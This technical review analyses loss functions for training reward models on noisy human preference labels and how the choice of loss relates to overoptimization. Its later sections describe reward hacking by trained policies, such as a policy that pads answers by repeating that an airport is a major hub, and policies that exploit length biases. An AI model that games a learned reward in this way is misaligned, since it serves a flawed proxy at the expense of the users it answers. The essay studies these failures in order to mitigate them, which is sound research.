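With 20% of labels flipped, the ramp loss is 13 points ahead of the logistic loss. It leads slightly even with no added flips, probably because some of those labels are wrong too. If all digits are equally common, the Bradley-Terry model labels the smaller digit as better in about 9% of pairs, mostly pairs of neighbouring digits.

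Flipping 10% of the labels barely lowers the linear loss's accuracy, but that accuracy starts 12 points below the logistic loss's. The linear loss's lack of saturation can account for this low starting accuracy almost exactly. Under the linear loss, an image's score rises with every comparison it wins and falls with every one it loses, whatever the other image. Digits from 5 to 9 win more than half their comparisons, so their scores keep rising, while the scores of digits from 0 to 4 keep falling. The network clips all scores to between −20 and 20, so the images should end up at one of the two limits. Of the 45 possible pairs of different digits, 25 have one digit in each group and are ranked correctly. The other 20 are ties, half of which are ranked correctly by chance. That gives 35 out of 45, or 77.8%, close to the measured 77.7%. Nishimori and colleagues don't report the scores, so this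 explanation is an inference, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Nishimori and colleagues prove that minimizing any of these losses ranks the responses correctly, but the calculation also shows a limit of this theory. The proof relies on a result about classifiers that can choose their output for each pair freely. A reward model can't do this because it gives each response a single score, and under the linear loss it can reduce the loss more by pushing 9 further from 0 than by separating 9 from 8. The ramp and sigmoid losses avoid this problem because they saturate on easy pairs and so give more weight to close comparisons, as the logistic loss does. They also saturate on badly misranked pairs, which makes them resistant to flipped labels, as the linear loss is.

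The network has far more opportunity to memorize wrong labels in 100 passes than in the usual one or two, so wrong labels would probably hurt the logistic loss less in an ordinary run.

Nishimori and colleagues also argue that when labels are flipped more often in one direction than the other, the errors can be treated as equal flips at the average rate, because swapping the two responses swaps the label. This holds if an annotator favours whichever response appears first and the order is random, but not for their own example of an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's. Suppose 60% of people prefer the GPT-3.5 answer to some prompt, and the annotator reverses 40% of the labels favouring GPT-3.5 and none of the others. GPT-4's answer then receives 64% of the labels, and no loss function can recover the true order from them.

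### Four ways to adjust the logistic weight

Several methods keep the logistic loss but change its weight to allow for flipped labels. Label smoothing minimizes $(1-\varepsilon)L(\Delta)+\varepsilon L(-\Delta)$ for an assumed error rate $\varepsilon$, which lowers every weight by $\varepsilon$. This is also the average loss when annotators flip labels at rate $\varepsilon$, so smoothing adds to the effect of real flips instead of correcting for it. If annotators flip 40% of labels, smoothing with $\varepsilon=0.4$ lowers the best gap for a unanimous preference from 0.41 to 0.08. Smoothing works better against overconfidence, because with $\varepsilon=0.1$ it pushes any gap above 2.2 back down.

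Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, make the opposite change. They look for a loss whose average over flipped labels equals the logistic loss on clean ones:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L(\Delta)-\varepsilon L(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}=L(\Delta)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\Delta$$

The right-hand side is the logistic loss plus a multiple of the linear loss. Every weight rises by $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0.125 for a 10% flip rate and 2 for 40%. Mislabelled pairs therefore get more weight too, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge, but each correctly labelled pair gains the same amount, and there are more of them. The method needs an estimate of the flip rate. Like the linear loss, it has no minimum, so a model that can memorize each label separately could lower the loss without limit.

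Another option is to apply maximum likelihood to the flipped labels directly. The probability of the observed label is $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)$, where $p=\sigma(\Delta)$. Up to a constant, the loss is

$$-\log(p+a),\qquad a=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon},\qquad \text{weight}=\frac{p(1-p)}{p+a}$$

This loss is bounded, and its weight falls towards zero for badly misranked pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues set it aside because its average differs from the clean logistic loss. This isn't a serious objection, because the loss still recovers the true preference rate if $\varepsilon$ is right. In *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in a different way for image classification. With two classes, their condition for full tolerance of random label flips is $a\ge\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, and the smallest $a$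 that meets it is the value that maximum likelihood gives.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, mix the logistic and sigmoid losses, giving the sigmoid part $\alpha$ times as much weight. In the notation used here, the gradient weight is

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\bigl(1+\alpha\,\sigma(\Delta)\bigr)$$

With their usual $\alpha=14$, it peaks at 1 very near a tie and levels off at 0.25 for badly misranked pairs. The next table compares the methods at the same gaps as before.

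| Method | Δ = −6 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 6 | Correct labels per wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 403 |
| Label smoothing, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.898 | 0.40 | −0.098 | both push the gap down |
| Corrected loss, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 9 |
| Corrected loss, $\varepsilon=0.4$ | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Flipped-label likelihood, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.019 | 0.40 | 0.0022 | 9 |
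| ROPO loss, $\alpha=14$ | 0.26 | 1.0 | 0.009 | 28 |

### How these methods perform

Chowdhury and colleagues ran one of the few tests that train a reward model on flipped labels. The task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, between 0 and 1. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, flipped 40% of the labels, trained reward models, and optimized a GPT-2 policy against each one with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The average true reward was 0.78 with the plain logistic loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the corrected loss, compared with 0.99 for clean labels.

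They also trained policies directly on the flipped labels. After 1,000 steps, DPO reached 0.88, label smoothing 0.83, IPO's squared loss 0.82, a hinge loss 0.90 and the corrected loss 0.99. Smoothing hurt the policy although it had helped the reward model, and the theory does not explain why. The task favours the corrected loss because the flips were random and their rate was known.

Nishimori and colleagues compared losses on more realistic data, but only by training policies. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for one pass over 20,000 pairs from HH or UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model's answers were more helpful than reference answers. They took only the loss from ROPO. The table shows win rates in percent.

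| Method | HH, 0% flips | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| Label smoothing | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| Corrected loss | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
| ROPO loss | 86.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 59.5 |
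| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss beat DPO in every column, but the differences are far smaller than on the digits. DPO lost only about 5 points when 40% of the labels were flipped. Many gaps are probably still small after a single pass, and near zero the logistic and sigmoid losses both behave like the linear loss. The sigmoid loss also leads by 3 points on UltraFeedback with no added flips, more than half its lead at 40%. Errors already in the dataset could explain that lead, but so could the learning rate, which was the same for every method. The ten seeds behind each figure vary the generated answers, not the training run. Nishimori and colleagues didn't include the linear loss.

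The corrected loss does no better than plain DPO here, even when given the true flip rate. The comparison may be unfair, because the formula in the paper's appendix has a plus sign where Chowdhury and colleagues have a minus. If the code matches that formula, the method tested was label smoothing on a different scale.

Besides its loss, ROPO filters the data and generates replacement pairs. Liang and colleagues added these parts one at a time for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy trained on UltraFeedback. With no added flips, their loss alone scored 89.2%, slightly below DPO's 90.6%. With 40% of labels flipped, it scored 86.3%, compared with 82.7% for DPO, and filtering raised this to 88.1%. At this flip rate, the loss contributed about twice as much as filtering, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part.

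### Hard pairs and mislabelled pairs have the same gaps

A gap of −6 can mean that either the label or the model is wrong. All the losses above depend only on the gap, so none can distinguish the two cases. A loss that ignores badly misranked pairs also ignores the correct labels that the model most needs. The sigmoid loss's slow recovery from large negative gaps, described earlier, is a drawback if the label is right.

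The gap does provide some evidence. If the model's probabilities are accurate and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are flipped at random, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{flipped}\mid\Delta)=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\,e^{\Delta}}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the probability that the label is wrong is 23% at a gap of −1, 45% at −2, 86% at −4 and 98% at −6. A label that the model mildly disagrees with probably reflects a genuine minority preference, while one it strongly disagrees with is almost certainly an error. These figures assume that the scores are calibrated. If the scores are overconfident and must be divided by a temperature of 3, a gap of −6 becomes −2, and the label is more likely right than wrong. The formula is least reliable early in training, when the model confidently misranks whole groups of pairs, such as those where the shorter answer is better.

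Data from Wang, Zheng and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained their ten models on the same HH pairs in different orders and averaged each pair's gap across the models. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative average, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. They also sorted held-out pairs by average gap and labeled them with GPT-4. GPT-4's labels matched the originals for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest gaps.

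They also divided the training data into tenths by average gap and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing on held-out pairs. Those trained on the next two, where gaps were near zero, were right about half the time. The remaining tenths gave good models, though the pairs with the largest gaps were not the best training set. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths made them useful for training.

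This is good evidence, though not proof, that many of the lowest-ranked labels are wrong. The held-out labels contain the same kinds of errors, and GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases, such as a bias toward longer answers. As with the hardest pairs in Gao, Li and colleagues' study, flipping the labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong.

*RLTHF* (2025), which sends selected pairs to human annotators, runs into the same ambiguity: according to its appendix, wrong labels get mixed up with the hard pairs that the method is designed to find. To clean its experimental data, the paper trains a reward model on all the human labels and flips every pair with a negative gap, which is 25% of HH and 20% of a Reddit summarization dataset. DPO did better on the flipped data, which suggests that the flips corrected more labels than they spoiled. But they also gave a wrong label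 to every correctly labeled hard pair that the reward model got wrong.

Changing the loss can help find wrong labels, but only because it trains a different model. Every loss in the last table except label smoothing falls steadily as the gap grows, so for a given model they all rank the pairs in the same order. Liang and colleagues trained policies on summarization data in which they had flipped some labels, then looked at the fifth of the pairs with the highest losses. With their loss, 60% of these were flipped pairs, compared with 34% for DPO. Under DPO, the losses of flipped and clean pairs became more alike as training went on. The logistic loss gives the flipped pairs the largest gradients, and once the model has memorized them, their gaps no longer stand out.

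### When wrong labels cluster on close pairs

The cancellation proof assumes every pair is equally likely to have its label flipped. Real annotators make more mistakes when two responses are nearly equal, which Nishimori and colleagues name as a limitation of their theory. For example, in one HH pair, both responses to a request for a running plan only ask what kind of running or programme the user wants. The ten models' average gap on this pair was 0.003, and the pair hardly has a correct label.

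The proof still gives a partial answer. If pair $i$ has its own flip rate $\varepsilon_i$, the average symmetric loss is

$$\sum_i(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,L(\Delta_i)+\text{a constant}$$

Label errors therefore act like a multiplier on each pair's weight. If annotators get 40% of close pairs and 5% of clear ones wrong, a close pair counts 0.2 and a clear pair 0.9. If a model can rank every pair correctly by a wide margin, doing so still gives the lowest loss. A more limited model will lose close distinctions first, because they count for less. If more than half the labels on a type of pair are wrong, the multiplier turns negative and the model learns the wrong order for those pairs.

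Wang, Zhou and colleagues prove a bound that covers flip rates that vary from example to example, provided that the correct label remains the most common one for each. They measure risk by the ratio between the steepest and shallowest slopes of the loss as a function of the predicted probability. The sigmoid loss is a straight line in that probability, so its ratio is 1 and the extra error is zero. For the logistic loss, the ratio is infinite and the bound provides no protection. They say developers don't simply use the sigmoid loss because symmetric losses like it are hard to optimize and tend to underfit. Their experiments are on images, so how a compromise between robustness and ease of optimization would work in a reward model is an open question.

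Close preferences make learning harder even without labelling mistakes. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound how much true reward is lost by choosing the response with the highest learned score. If $e$ is the mean squared error of the scores, the lost reward is at most proportional to $e^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0, with no restriction on close calls, towards 1, when the best response always wins clearly. For $e=0.01$, the bound falls from 0.22 to 0.01 times a constant as $\alpha$ rises from 0 towards 1. This improvement comes from clearer comparisons in the data, however the scores are fitted, so changing the loss function can't replace it.

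### Filtering and relabelling

The reward gap can't show whether a label is wrong, so some methods add other information. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from features that include the responses' lengths and the current reward gap. If the reward model has a length bias, it may learn to assign high flip probabilities to the labels that would correct that bias.

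*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) instead changes the DPO loss so that an example's influence falls back to zero as it becomes more extreme. The paper reports that no earlier DPO variant it examined has this property. ROPO's weight, for instance, stops falling at 0.25. The paper's method flags many HH labels as wrong, and removing those pairs also improved policies trained with other losses. When the evidence is weak, removing a pair is safer than flipping its label, because a mistake loses one useful pair instead of adding a wrong label. Liang and colleagues recommend dropping about 20% of pairs, but warn that dropping a fixed fraction removes good data if fewer labels are wrong.

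Having more people label a pair is the most direct way to tell whether it is hard or mislabelled, and the gap can show which pairs to relabel. In the earlier example, 10% of labels were wrong and the model ranked 90% of comparisons correctly. The pairs where the model disagrees with the label make up only 18% of the dataset but include nine tenths of the wrong labels. Collecting three new labels for each of these pairs would add 54% to the original label count. If each new label also has a 10% chance of error, the majority of the three is wrong for about 3% of these pairs, compared with half before relabelling.

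Majority voting helps much less on close pairs. If annotators are wrong 40% of the time, a majority of three is still wrong 35% of the time, and a majority of five is wrong 32% of the time. Training on the share of votes is better for these pairs than picking a winner, because the logistic loss can then recover how divided people are.

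## What the loss does to overoptimization and reward hacking

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained a small policy against a single reward model. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy named the right one, then repeated over and over that it was a major hub. The reward model had apparently learned to give long answers high scores whatever they contained.

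One explanation for failures like this is that the logistic loss keeps widening score gaps throughout training because its gradient never reaches zero. The wider gaps would then produce extreme scores on responses unlike the training data, and reinforcement learning would find those responses because it searches for high scores. The first step follows from the formula for the gradient weight. Gao and colleagues, and later Coste and colleagues, used gold reward models to show that policies exploit errors in a learned reward. There is much less evidence that growing gaps cause those errors, and no published experiment seems to follow the whole sequence for a reward model trained with the hinge or linear loss.

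### Growth has to be uneven to do lasting harm

Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 to the score for each unit of length and 1.5 for each unit of correctness. Making an answer 10 units longer raises its score by 3, as much as making it 2 units more correct. If further training doubles both weights, each change raises the score by 6. Every ranking stays the same, so best-of-N selection picks the same responses. In reinforcement learning, the reward would count twice as much relative to the KL penalty, but doubling the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ would cancel this exactly.

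Growth therefore does lasting damage only if the features that grow more than others are unreliable on new responses. The loss can affect the features' relative growth, for instance through gradient starvation. But a loss that has zero gradient on the training pairs doesn't limit the scores of other responses. If a reward model trained with the hinge loss adds 0.1 per unit of length, a policy can still gain 10 points by writing 100 more units.

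### Hidden states move apart

Hong and colleagues trace the growth to the hidden states. Since the length of the head's weight vector stays near 1, the logistic loss can widen a reward gap only by moving the two hidden states apart or by turning their difference towards the weight vector. In two 3-billion-parameter models, the distances between hidden states became more skewed as they grew, with a few pairs much further apart than the rest.

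They argue that large variation in the length of hidden states is a major cause of poor scores on new data. Their measurements support this only weakly. With the logistic loss, the average length differed between training and unseen data, but all the plotted averages were within about 2% of one another for the Llama model and 7% for the Qwen model. At a fixed angle, the score is proportional to the length, so a 7% change would move a score of 3 by only about 0.2. Extreme scores probably come mostly from changes in the direction of the hidden states.

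The effective rank of a set of hidden states is roughly the number of directions they spread over. For an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained with the logistic loss, it was 23 on the training data and 34 on RM-Bench. This suggests that the benchmark's responses varied in directions the training data had hardly used. Training would then have done little to determine how the model scores differences in those directions.

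### Five losses on unfamiliar responses

The most useful comparison for this question comes from the same paper. Hong and colleagues used a gold reward model, ArmoRM, to label 51,200 pairs from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from 17 language models. They trained four reward models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on these pairs with each of five losses, using four random seeds. They then tested the reward models on new prompts, on responses from four language models that were not used in the training data, and on both together.

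Besides the logistic and hinge losses, they tried a normalized loss, which divides the gap by the size of the two scores before applying the logistic loss:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_c-r_r}{\sqrt{r_c^2+r_r^2}}\right)$$

A margin-boosting loss adds the pointwise cross-entropy terms $-\log\sigma(r_c)$ and $-\log\sigma(-r_r)$ to the logistic loss, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Batch-sum regularization adds a small penalty on the average score in the batch.

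The table gives Kendall's τ, the fraction of pairs that the reward model orders as the gold model does minus the fraction it orders the other way. A τ of 0.6 means the two models agree on 80% of pairs.

| Loss | New prompts, average of four models | New response models, Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.671 | 0.512 | 0.620 | 0.560 | 0.592 |
| Hinge | 0.667 | 0.517 | 0.621 | 0.559 | 0.578 |
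| Normalized | 0.622 | 0.450 | 0.554 | 0.450 | 0.530 |
| Margin-boosting | 0.653 | 0.493 | 0.592 | 0.519 | 0.560 |
| Logistic with batch-sum regularization | 0.682 | 0.525 | 0.640 | 0.562 | 0.599 |

Responses from unfamiliar language models were harder to rank than responses to unfamiliar prompts. This matters for reinforcement learning because a policy's style drifts away from the reward model's training responses as the policy learns.

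If continued growth were the main problem, the hinge loss, which stops at the margin, should beat the logistic loss on unfamiliar responses. It did better for both Llama models, by 0.005 and 0.002, but worse for both Qwen models, by 0.001 and 0.013. The pattern was the same when the prompts were also new. Hong and colleagues take the hinge loss's occasional wins as support for their explanation, but the Qwen results count equally against it, and the largest difference favours the logistic loss.

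The margin-boosting loss was predicted to do worse than the logistic loss because it pushes scores apart harder, and it did worse everywhere. But its extra terms are the same pointwise cross-entropy that failed in Liu and colleagues' test of eight losses, which could explain the result even if growth played no part.

The normalized loss is the same for scores of 1 and −1 as for scores of 10 and −10, so it removes the incentive for scores to grow. It scored lowest for every model on every test. This is evidence against score growth as the main cause, but the normalized loss also treats equal gaps differently. It is much larger for scores of 9 and 7 than for scores of 1 and −1, which are also 2 apart.

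### What batch-sum regularization constrains

For a batch of $n$ pairs, which contains $2n$ responses, the penalty is the square of the average score $\bar r$:

$$L_{\text{BSR}}=\bar r^{\,2}=\left(\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{c,i}+r_{r,i}\right)\right)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{BSR}}}{\partial r}=\frac{\bar r}{n}\ \text{ for every score } r \text{ in the batch}$$

Hong and colleagues give a different gradient, with the individual score where $\bar r$ should be. Their version would pull a score of 10 down and a score of −10 up, and they use this to explain the penalty's effect on outliers. The correct gradient moves every score in the batch by the same amount in the same direction. If one response scores 10, another −10 and the rest average 0, the penalty is zero. The error undermines their explanation, but it probably didn't affect the experiments, because training software normally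 computes gradients from the loss itself.

Averaging over random batches shows what else the penalty can do. Let $m_i$ be the average of the two scores in pair $i$. The expected penalty is

$$\left(\mathbb{E}[m]\right)^2+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(m)}{n}$$

The second term discourages differences between pairs' average scores, but it is very weak with 128 pairs in a batch. Neither term includes the score gap between the two responses in a pair. Batch-sum regularization therefore doesn't change the gradient weight at any given gap or directly limit how far the gaps grow.

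Batch-sum regularization fixes the average score, and even a tiny penalty is enough because the logistic loss doesn't constrain that average. Fixing the average can't change any ranking by itself, so the improvement in τ must come indirectly, through the penalty's effect on the hidden states. Hong and colleagues found that the lengths of the hidden-state vectors varied less with the penalty. It is still unclear why that would help the model rank unfamiliar responses. The improvement is modest, at most 0.02 in the table, or about one more correctly ranked pair in a hundred. Xie and colleagues found no gain from batch-sum regularization in their comparison.

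### Training policies against the regularized reward model

Hong and colleagues also used their reward models to train policies, but only those trained with the plain logistic loss and with batch-sum regularization, not those trained with the hinge loss. They used RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. They sampled two responses per prompt, so each update depends on the difference between the two rewards, and a shift in the average score cancels out.

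In the first experiment, 3-billion-parameter reward models were used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy for five passes through the prompts, and ArmoRM provided the gold score. The gold score rose in both runs for the first half of training. It then kept rising under the regularized reward model but levelled off under the plain one, even though the plain model's learned reward was still rising. The two learned rewards covered similar ranges, about 2 points each, so a difference in scale doesn't easily explain the result. This is good evidence that a small change to the training objective can delay overoptimization, but the change wasn't to how the loss saturates.

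The second experiment used 8-billion-parameter reward models and the Skywork data. The plain model was the one Liu and colleagues released, not a matched rerun, so other differences in training could have contributed to the results. On RM-Bench, the results depended on the penalty strength $\lambda$.

| Reward model | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
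| $\lambda=0.0001$ | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| $\lambda=0.001$ | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| $\lambda=0.01$ | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

Overall accuracy barely changed. Duan and colleagues explain that the worse response in the hard pairs is deliberately longer and better formatted. A reward model that relies less on length and formatting should do better on those pairs and worse on pairs where these features point to the right answer, and the results in the table fit that pattern. The stronger penalty seems to have weakened a bias without making the model more accurate overall. This could still help when training a policy, since a policy can exploit such a bias. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a reward model's accuracy on the hard pairs correlates most closely with the quality of the resulting policy, while accuracy on the easy pairs hardly correlates at all.

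They trained one policy with the regularized reward model ($\lambda=0.001$) and another with the plain model. The average response length on AlpacaEval 2 was 2,247 before reinforcement learning, 2,180 with the plain model and 1,337 with the regularized one. The length-corrected win rates, in the same order, were 2.6%, 8.4% and 9.0%. The 0.6-point difference between the two trained policies means little because each comes from a single run, but the policy trained with the regularized model reached about the same quality with answers almost 40% shorter.

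The reward scales differed much more here. During training, the plain model's scores ranged from about −11 to −5, and the regularized model's from about −1 to 1. Both runs used $\beta=0.05$, so the KL penalty was about three times stronger relative to the rewards with the regularized model. A stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to its starting point, and so keep the length near 2,247. The drop to 1,337 therefore probably reflects a real difference in what the two models reward.

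### Overoptimization under DPO, IPO and SLiC

Two studies from 2024 compared losses more directly, but they trained policies on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO's logistic loss, IPO's squared loss and SLiC's hinge loss. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, at seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset.

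All three losses led to overoptimization. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak penalties, most policies were at their best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rate with the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning,

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are constants. It peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The fit had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in $d$ did about as well.

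DPO and SLiC performed similarly, even though SLiC's hinge loss stops widening the gap at a fixed size and DPO's logistic loss doesn't. This is some evidence against the idea that endless growth in the gap causes overoptimization. IPO overoptimized less and stayed closer to the reference model at the same $\beta$, and the largest model trained with it showed almost no decline. IPO's squared loss shrinks large gaps, which may help even if only stopping their growth doesn't.

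The results from Tang and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. They trained summarization policies with six losses over a wide range of $\beta$ and used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the gold judge. When they plotted gold quality against KL divergence, the curves for the six losses looked much the same, with similar peaks at similar distances from the reference model. The best $\beta$ was around 1 for the squared loss and its truncated version, and around 10 for most of the others. At the same large $\beta$, the squared losses kept the policy closest to the reference model, the hinge loss was in between, and the logistic loss was among those that let the policy move furthest. IPO's advantage at a fixed $\beta$ may therefore come mostly from a stronger penalty, which DPO could match by raising $\beta$.

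Rafailov and colleagues also show why no choice of loss on the gap can rule out overoptimization. Suppose the data contain two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A, and a third response, C, never appears. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B have equal scores. A policy can reach this minimum by giving A and B a probability of 50% each, or by giving almost all the probability to C and splitting the rest equally between A and B. In a toy model of text generation, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved probability onto sequences outside the data. Comparing A with B doesn't determine a reward model's score for C either, so that score depends on how the network generalizes.

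This generalization relied partly on length. Rafailov and colleagues found that a response's length alone predicted its DPO-style score more accurately for smaller models and for policies under stronger KL penalties. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't prevent overoptimization, apparently because the policies exploited other features.

### Changing only the reward model's loss

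Few experiments change only a reward model's loss and then optimize a policy against the resulting model. Chowdhury and colleagues' PPO experiment did, but it used flipped labels, so its results are more about wrong labels than about growing reward gaps.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, compared the plain logistic loss with a margin version. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by a gold model, then used them for best-of-N selection with up to 405 responses per prompt. With the Mistral reward model trained on the plain loss, the gold score peaked and then declined while the learned score kept rising. Adding the margin made the reward models somewhat more robust. A margin delays saturation and leads to larger gaps, so if larger gaps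 caused overoptimization, the margin should have made the models less robust.

Neither version was robust enough for reinforcement learning. When Yang and colleagues trained a Gemma policy with PPO, the gold scores for the baseline reward models started to fall early in training. Their own method preserves what the hidden states already encode by keeping the language model's output layer and training it on text alongside the reward head. This helped more than changing how the loss depends on the gap. It raised the Mistral model's best-of-N gold score by about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the plain loss, and the gold score kept rising under PPO.

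Duan and colleagues report RM-Bench results for the plain and margin losses with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The margin raised accuracy on hard pairs from 33.6% to 34.9% and lowered it on easy pairs from 76.4% to 74.9%, a much smaller trade-off than Hong and colleagues found with batch-sum regularization. Both hard-pair accuracies are well below chance, so both reward models usually scored the longer, better-formatted response higher even though it was worse. The plain model's scores on those pairs correlated with length at 0.49. Duan and colleagues' Bayesian reward model reduced this to 0.12, but it also replaces the reward head and adds a penalty, so the improvement is little evidence about the choice of loss.

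### Score scale and the KL penalty

The scale of the scores affects comparisons that use reinforcement learning because, under a KL penalty, doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that policy training can therefore turn a small error in the score gap into a large shift in probability.

Reward models trained with different losses can learn the same preferences but put rewards on different scales. For a 70% preference, the ideal gaps calculated earlier are 0.85 under the logistic loss and 0.42 under the exponential loss. Suppose the reference model gives both responses a probability of 50%, and $\beta=0.5$. The policy then gives the preferred response a probability of 84% with the logistic gap and 70% with the exponential one. An experimenter who used the same $\beta$ for both might conclude that the exponential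 loss prevents overoptimization, when its smaller reward gap has only made the penalty relatively stronger.

Normalizing the scores helps, and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes this as usual practice for keeping training stable. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores on the reference model's responses gives every reward model the same overall scale, but it doesn't remove differences in the shape of the score distribution, such as a few extreme scores. A fair comparison would also try several values of $\beta$ and compare gold scores at equal KL divergence, as Tang and colleagues did for policies.

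Best-of-N selection avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Its KL divergence from the original policy depends only on N. The usual formula, $\log N-(N-1)/N$, gives about 5 for N = 405. This makes best-of-N results, such as the gains Xie and colleagues report for NormBT, easier to compare across losses, but they can't reveal problems that depend on the size of the scores.

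### Reward variance

The scores also affect how quickly a policy improves. Write $\lambda=1/\beta$, so that the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\lambda r}$, and let $g$ be the true reward. Differentiating with respect to $\lambda$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\operatorname{Var}(r),\qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[g]=\operatorname{Cov}(g,r)$$

where the variance and covariance are over the policy's own responses to a prompt. Relaxing the penalty raises the learned reward in proportion to its variance, and raises the true reward only as far as the two vary together. If all the responses score the same, the policy has nothing to learn from that prompt.

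A more accurate reward model can therefore improve the policy more slowly. Suppose the policy has two equally likely responses to each prompt, whose true rewards differ by 1. One reward model ranks every pair correctly but with gaps of only 0.1. Another has gaps of 2 but ranks 20% of the pairs incorrectly. The average covariance is 0.025 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so the less accurate model initially improves the policy twelve times as fast. A separate 2025 paper by Razin and others, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, is about the role of reward variance.

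Rescaling the scores would fix this example, but not a reward model that gives many different responses nearly the same score. The linear loss may have produced such a model in Nishimori and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits. If it pushed the scores of all digits from 5 to 9 to the same upper limit, a policy would quickly learn to avoid 0 to 4 and then get no more reward for a 9 than for a 5. The variance of the scores would be large across all digits but zero among those the policy still produced.

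### Validation loss and random seeds

Developers usually choose between reward models by their loss or accuracy on held-out pairs, but neither reliably predicts overoptimization. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models of 44 million parameters on the same data with the same logistic loss, varying only the random seed, which changed the head's initial weights and the order of the data. Their held-out losses differed slightly. The model with the highest loss was robust under best-of-N selection, while others with lower losses overoptimized. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found no clear relationship between accuracy on preference pairs and win rate among DPO, IPO and SLiC policies of the same size.

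If the random seed alone can determine whether a reward model overoptimizes, comparing losses with one run each can't separate the effect of the loss from chance.

Coste and colleagues used the variation between seeds to reduce overoptimization. They scored each response with all five models and used either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. An error in one model then matters less, because the other four probably don't share it. In their experiments with 25% of labels flipped, preventing overoptimization with a single reward model required a KL penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. With the combined scores, a KL penalty of 0.01 was enough. An ensemble can't correct a bias that all its members learn from the data, such as a preference for length.

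### Saturating the reward during policy training

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and limit the reward that the policy receives. For example, the reward can be

$$\tilde r(y)=\sigma\bigl(r(y)-r_0\bigr)$$

where $r_0$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. With a calibrated Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that people would prefer the new response to the reference. Raising the score from 0 to 2 above the reference increases the reward by 0.38, while raising it from 6 to 8 adds only 0.002. The policy gains little by searching for extreme scores. Fu and colleagues study changes of this general kind in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025).

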